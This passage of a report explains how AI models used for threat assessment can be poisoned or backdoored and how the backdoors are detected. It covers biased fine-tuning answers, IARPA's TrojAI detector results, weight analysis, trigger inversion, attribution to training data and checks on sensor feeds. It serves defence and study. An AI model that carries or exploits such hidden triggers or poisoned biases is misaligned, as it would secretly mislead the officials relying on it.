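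The attack needs a lot of access to the fine-tuning data. The main tests used only poisoned data. When the researchers mixed in clean answers, the effect depended on the proportion of poisoned answers, not their number, unlike the backdoor that needed only 250 documents. The danger therefore comes mainly from whoever supplies a large part of a fine-tuning set. The researchers did not test whether people could spot the poisoned answers, and a favourite country is much simpler than a threat judgement.

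### How TrojAI tested its detectors

A ministry that buys a model may never see the training data. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started its TrojAI programme with this problem in mind. From 2020, research teams built software to check finished models for backdoors, which the programme called Trojans.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes more than twenty test rounds. Testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The early rounds used image classifiers. Later rounds added models with up to 9 billion parameters that analyse text, play simple games, find malware or generate language.

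Teams developed their detectors on published models and then submitted them to NIST, which ran them offline on hidden models, so the researchers could not examine those models by hand. The main measure eventually became the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

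### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

Weight analysis looks for unusual patterns in a model's weights, or parameters, without running the model. Suppose a model sorts pictures of vehicles into ten types, and a backdoor makes it label any vehicle with a certain painted symbol as a civilian truck. The model then labels a far wider range of pictures as trucks than as any other type. In many common designs, this leaves unusually large positive weights in the part of the final layer that computes the truck score. A detector can add up the final-layer weights for each type and check whether one total is much larger than the others.

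Other detectors calculate many statistics from every layer, then train a classifier on models already known to be clean or backdoored. Two models can do the same job with their internal units in a different order, which makes their statistics harder to compare. Sorting the weights by size removes this difference. In one set of traffic-sign models trained from scratch, sorting raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. But it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for a group of image models in one TrojAI round, where models typically started from the same pre-trained weights. Their units were already in matching positions, so sorting removed useful information.

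Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger by running the model. The software starts with ordinary pictures of tanks, calculates which small changes would push the model's answer towards "truck", makes those changes and repeats. If it finds one small pattern that makes the model label many different pictures as trucks, the model may have a backdoor. The pattern also gives investigators something to test, whereas weight analysis gives only a suspicion score. However, trigger inversion takes much more computing than weight analysis, and it works best when the trigger is small and always looks the same.

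These are some of the AUC scores that teams achieved:

| Models tested | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Simple games, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detection, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
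| Network traffic analysis, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | not given | 1.00 |

Neither method was always better, and a method that scored well in one round did not always score well in the next. Weight analysis scored 0.96 on object detectors in 2022 but only 0.75 on a new set six months later. It also tended to get worse as models grew, because a backdoor can hide in many tiny changes. Teams often had to rework their detectors for each new kind of model.

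### What TrojAI left unsolved

The perfect score for large language models came from a test set of only 12 models, whose triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. The testers later tried the four best detectors on models with less reliable triggers. Some still did well, but the worst did little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors had hardly affected the detectors, with a median fall in AUC of less than 0.05. An adversary might accept a weak backdoor, because a trigger that appears on every ship in a convoy and works one time in three will still make the model miss a third of the ships.

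Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved "security crisis", despite the perfect score. The number of possible text triggers is enormous, and an attacker could use an idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger instead of a fixed phrase. The programme also did not cover the largest models, advanced reasoning models or AI agents.

Clean models also caused false alarms. A model trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to associate grass with cows, and a detector can mistake this shortcut for a backdoor. Finding such a shortcut is not evidence of an attack, but the ministry would want to fix it even if nobody had planted it, because an adversary could exploit it much as it would a backdoor.

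Removing a backdoor is harder than finding one. TrojAI scored repairs by multiplying the proportional fall in the trigger's success rate by the share of ordinary accuracy the model kept. A repair that cuts a trigger's success rate from 100 to 10 per cent and keeps 90 per cent of the accuracy scores 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. In one image test, a method that corrected the model's internal signals cut the trigger's success rate to 7 per cent with little loss of accuracy. Reese and colleagues still conclude that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

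Questioning a model can also help detect tampering. When Draganov and colleagues directly questioned models with a hidden bias towards Reagan, another model flagged that "something is off" in every evaluation, but it also flagged a clean model 30 per cent of the time. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.3 (1/0.3), enough to raise a 1 per cent estimated probability of tampering to about 3 per cent. Questioning was much less effective on models that showed their bias only after a trigger.

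Banerjee and Aarne recommend inspecting both the data and the model, and monitoring how the model behaves in use, because its integrity may never be certain. For threat assessment, this means testing the finished estimate as well as the model.

### Recomputing the estimate without each feed

Source removal is a simple test of the finished estimate. The ministry recalculates the estimate with each feed left out in turn. The twenty independent anomalies, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, raised the chance of a raid from 1 to 66 per cent. Suppose twelve came from the road sensors, five from intercepted radio traffic and three from regional news.

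| Feed removed | Anomalies left | Joint likelihood ratio | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 190 | 66% |
| Regional news | 17 | 87 | 47% |
| Radio intercepts | 15 | 51 | 34% |
| Road sensors | 8 | 8.2 | 8% |

The official now knows that the warning depends mainly on the road sensors, so those are where a check by the ministry would be most useful. The sensors may still be accurate. If raiders really are approaching by road, good sensors ought to have the largest effect, so an official who automatically dismissed the most influential feed would often lose the best source.

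Removing a feed can also raise the estimate. In the earlier example, a satellite image of empty assembly areas lowered the estimate from 66 to about 9 per cent. If an adversary had replaced the image, leaving it out would show how much the lower estimate depended on it. A ministry that checks only for feeds that increase the estimate would miss this kind of deception.

Removing feeds one at a time can miss the effect of a shared source. Suppose three news sites carry the same false report, which has a likelihood ratio of 10, and the software correctly counts it once. The report raises the estimate from 1 to 9 per cent. Removing any one site does not change the estimate, because the other two still carry the report. The ministry has to remove all three together to see the effect, so it should also group feeds by owner, data link and original source, and test removing each group.

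With ten feeds, there are 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations to remove. Software that multiplies likelihood ratios can recalculate all of them almost instantly. A language model that writes an assessment would need a new run for each combination, and probably several, because its answers can vary even when the documents stay the same. Removing a feed also does not remove what the model learned from it during training.

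### Tracing an answer to its training data

The equivalent test for training data is to retrain the model without one item and see whether the answer changes. Draganov and colleagues started from a collection of 52,000 questions and answers, so testing each one would take 52,000 training runs.

A cheaper approach estimates the effect from a single trained model. Each training item pulls the model's parameters in a certain direction, called its gradient. If gᵢ is the gradient for item i, g is the gradient for the answer under investigation, n is the number of items and H is a table describing how the training error curves as the parameters change, then

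effect of removing item i ≈ (1/n) gᵀH⁻¹gᵢ

The effect is the change in the model's error on that answer, so a positive result means the item made the answer more likely. H has one entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, H would have a billion billion entries, so in practice software has to approximate it.

| Method | What it measures | Main cost | Main weakness |
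|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain without each item | The item's actual effect | One training run per item | Misses items that matter only as a group |
| Estimate from gradients | The item's approximate effect | A gradient for every item, plus an approximation of H | Can be inaccurate for large networks |
| Search for similar text | Resemblance to the answer | One search after indexing the data | Similar text may not have caused the answer |
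| Retrain without each supplier | The supplier's actual effect | One training run per supplier | Does not identify individual items |

Phantom Transfer would be difficult to trace to individual items. A search for text about Britain would find little, because the attackers removed such text, and deleting one answer from thousands would barely change the model. Retraining the model with each supplier's data left out in turn would be more promising. Ten suppliers would require ten training runs. If the bias toward Britain disappeared when one supplier's data was left out, that would be strong evidence of its source. The ministry can do this only if it has kept a record of who supplied what.

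### Deception as a competing explanation

Once the ministry knows that its warning depends on the road sensors, someone has to check that their data is accurate. An engineer could drive a lorry past a sensor at an agreed time and see whether it appears in the data. This would expose a dead sensor or a replayed recording, but not a forger who adds false vehicles to real ones. To catch that forger, someone has to watch the road on a night when the sensor reports a convoy. Human sources need the same kind of test. Testing Curveball would have meant asking him about details that only someone who had seen the supposed weapons work could know, rather than about the buildings.

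Analysts can also give forgery its own probability, as in the earlier example where all twenty indicators appeared at once. Suppose the ministry initially puts the chance of a raid at 1 per cent and the chance that someone is forging sensor data without planning a raid at another 1 per cent. A burst of twelve sensor anomalies appears in 0.1 per cent of ordinary weeks, 2.3 per cent of weeks before a raid, and half of weeks with forgery. The other eight anomalies come from feeds the forger does not control and favour a raid by about 8 to 1.

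| Explanation | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A raid is coming | 1% | 24% |
| Forged sensor data and no raid | 1% | 63% |
| Neither | 98% | 12% |

The estimated probability of a raid falls from 66 to 24 per cent because forgery explains the burst better. These inputs are all invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If the initial probability of forgery is 0.1 per cent, the estimated probability of a raid is 56 per cent and that of forgery falls to 15 per cent.

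Deception is a dangerous explanation because it can account for almost anything, including the wall that contradicted Curveball's story. It is useful only if it predicts something that the alternatives do not. If someone has forged the sensor data, for example, a patrol should find no fresh tracks on the road. If the ministry has no similar prediction to check, calling the evidence deceptive only lets it keep its existing opinion.

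### The cost of rejecting the wrong explanation

A less probable explanation sometimes deserves more attention than the most probable one. In its 1990 report on the Soviet war scare, the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board proposed weighing each scenario by its probability and by the harm that wrongly rejecting it could cause.

Suppose the ministry rates the harm of ignoring a real raid at 100 and the harm of falling for a forgery at 20, because the forgery would send troops to the border for nothing and alarm the neighbouring country. With the probabilities in the table, the expected harm is 24 (0.24 × 100) from ignoring the warning and about 13 (0.63 × 20) from acting on it. The ministry should therefore prepare for a raid, even though forgery is more than twice as likely. It could look for a response that makes sense in both cases, such as sending a patrol and quietly putting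 a nearby unit on notice.

This method can also help an adversary. The more terrible the threat, the less probable it has to be before an official feels obliged to act, so a forger has a reason to invent something catastrophic. The false report of nuclear components on a Chinese ship would have put pressure on officials to act even if officers had doubted it. If the harm and the probability were given as separate numbers, the official could at least see which of them was driving the decision.

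### How readily people accept automated advice

All these checks depend on people being willing to question the software. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. It can make someone act on a false alert, or do nothing because no alert appeared. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good automated advice.

Trusting a wrong automated identification and rejecting a correct one have both contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot air defence system misidentified friendly aircraft. Its operators' established practice was to rely on the automatic settings, and three people died. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026),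 the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. The results also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

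The middle group is a particular concern for a ministry that has just given its analysts a new tool and a short course on using it. However, the survey respondents were members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable substitute because relatively junior personnel do this kind of identification, and they saw no reason to expect the two groups to differ.

In their later study with Samotin, however, military cadets were less prone to both biases than the public. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took the same test, and the researchers compared them with 702 similar members of the public from the earlier survey. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that military training was the reason. The public had taken the test at least two years earlier, when fewer people had used chatbots. The cadets were also volunteers, 45 per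 cent of those invited, and were students, not working analysts.

Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. This gives a patient adversary an advantage, because users will have learned to stop checking a model that has been right for years.

Automation can also leave fewer people to check the information. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which combines data to help find targets, with a team of about twenty. Kahn and colleagues compare its performance with that of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than two thousand people. Some of those people would only have been passing information along, but others might have noticed errors in it.

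### When a human reviewer is an independent check

A reviewer's approval is also evidence, so it has a likelihood ratio. Suppose that nine out of ten of the ministry's estimates are sound, and that a reviewer who can consult other sources approves 95 per cent of the sound estimates and 50 per cent of the corrupted ones. Approval has a likelihood ratio of 1.9 (95/50) and raises the chance that an estimate is sound from 90 to about 94 per cent. If the reviewer sees only the corrupted feed, and therefore approves 95 per cent of both kinds, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 90 per cent. Adding a second or third reviewer who sees only that feed would not raise it.

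Participants in the experiments had to answer before they saw any advice, which let the researchers measure how far it moved them. A ministry could adopt this step at little expense by asking its reviewers to write down their own estimate before they see the model's. This would reduce the influence of the model's answer, but a reviewer who had read about the same nineteen false vehicles might still reach the same wrong conclusion.

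The reviewer therefore also needs information that the adversary is unlikely to control, and enough time and authority to use it. To verify a convoy on the northern road, for example, the reviewer could phone the border post and ask someone to look at the road. The call would be less useful if the officer couldn't see the road and checked the ministry's sensor display instead.
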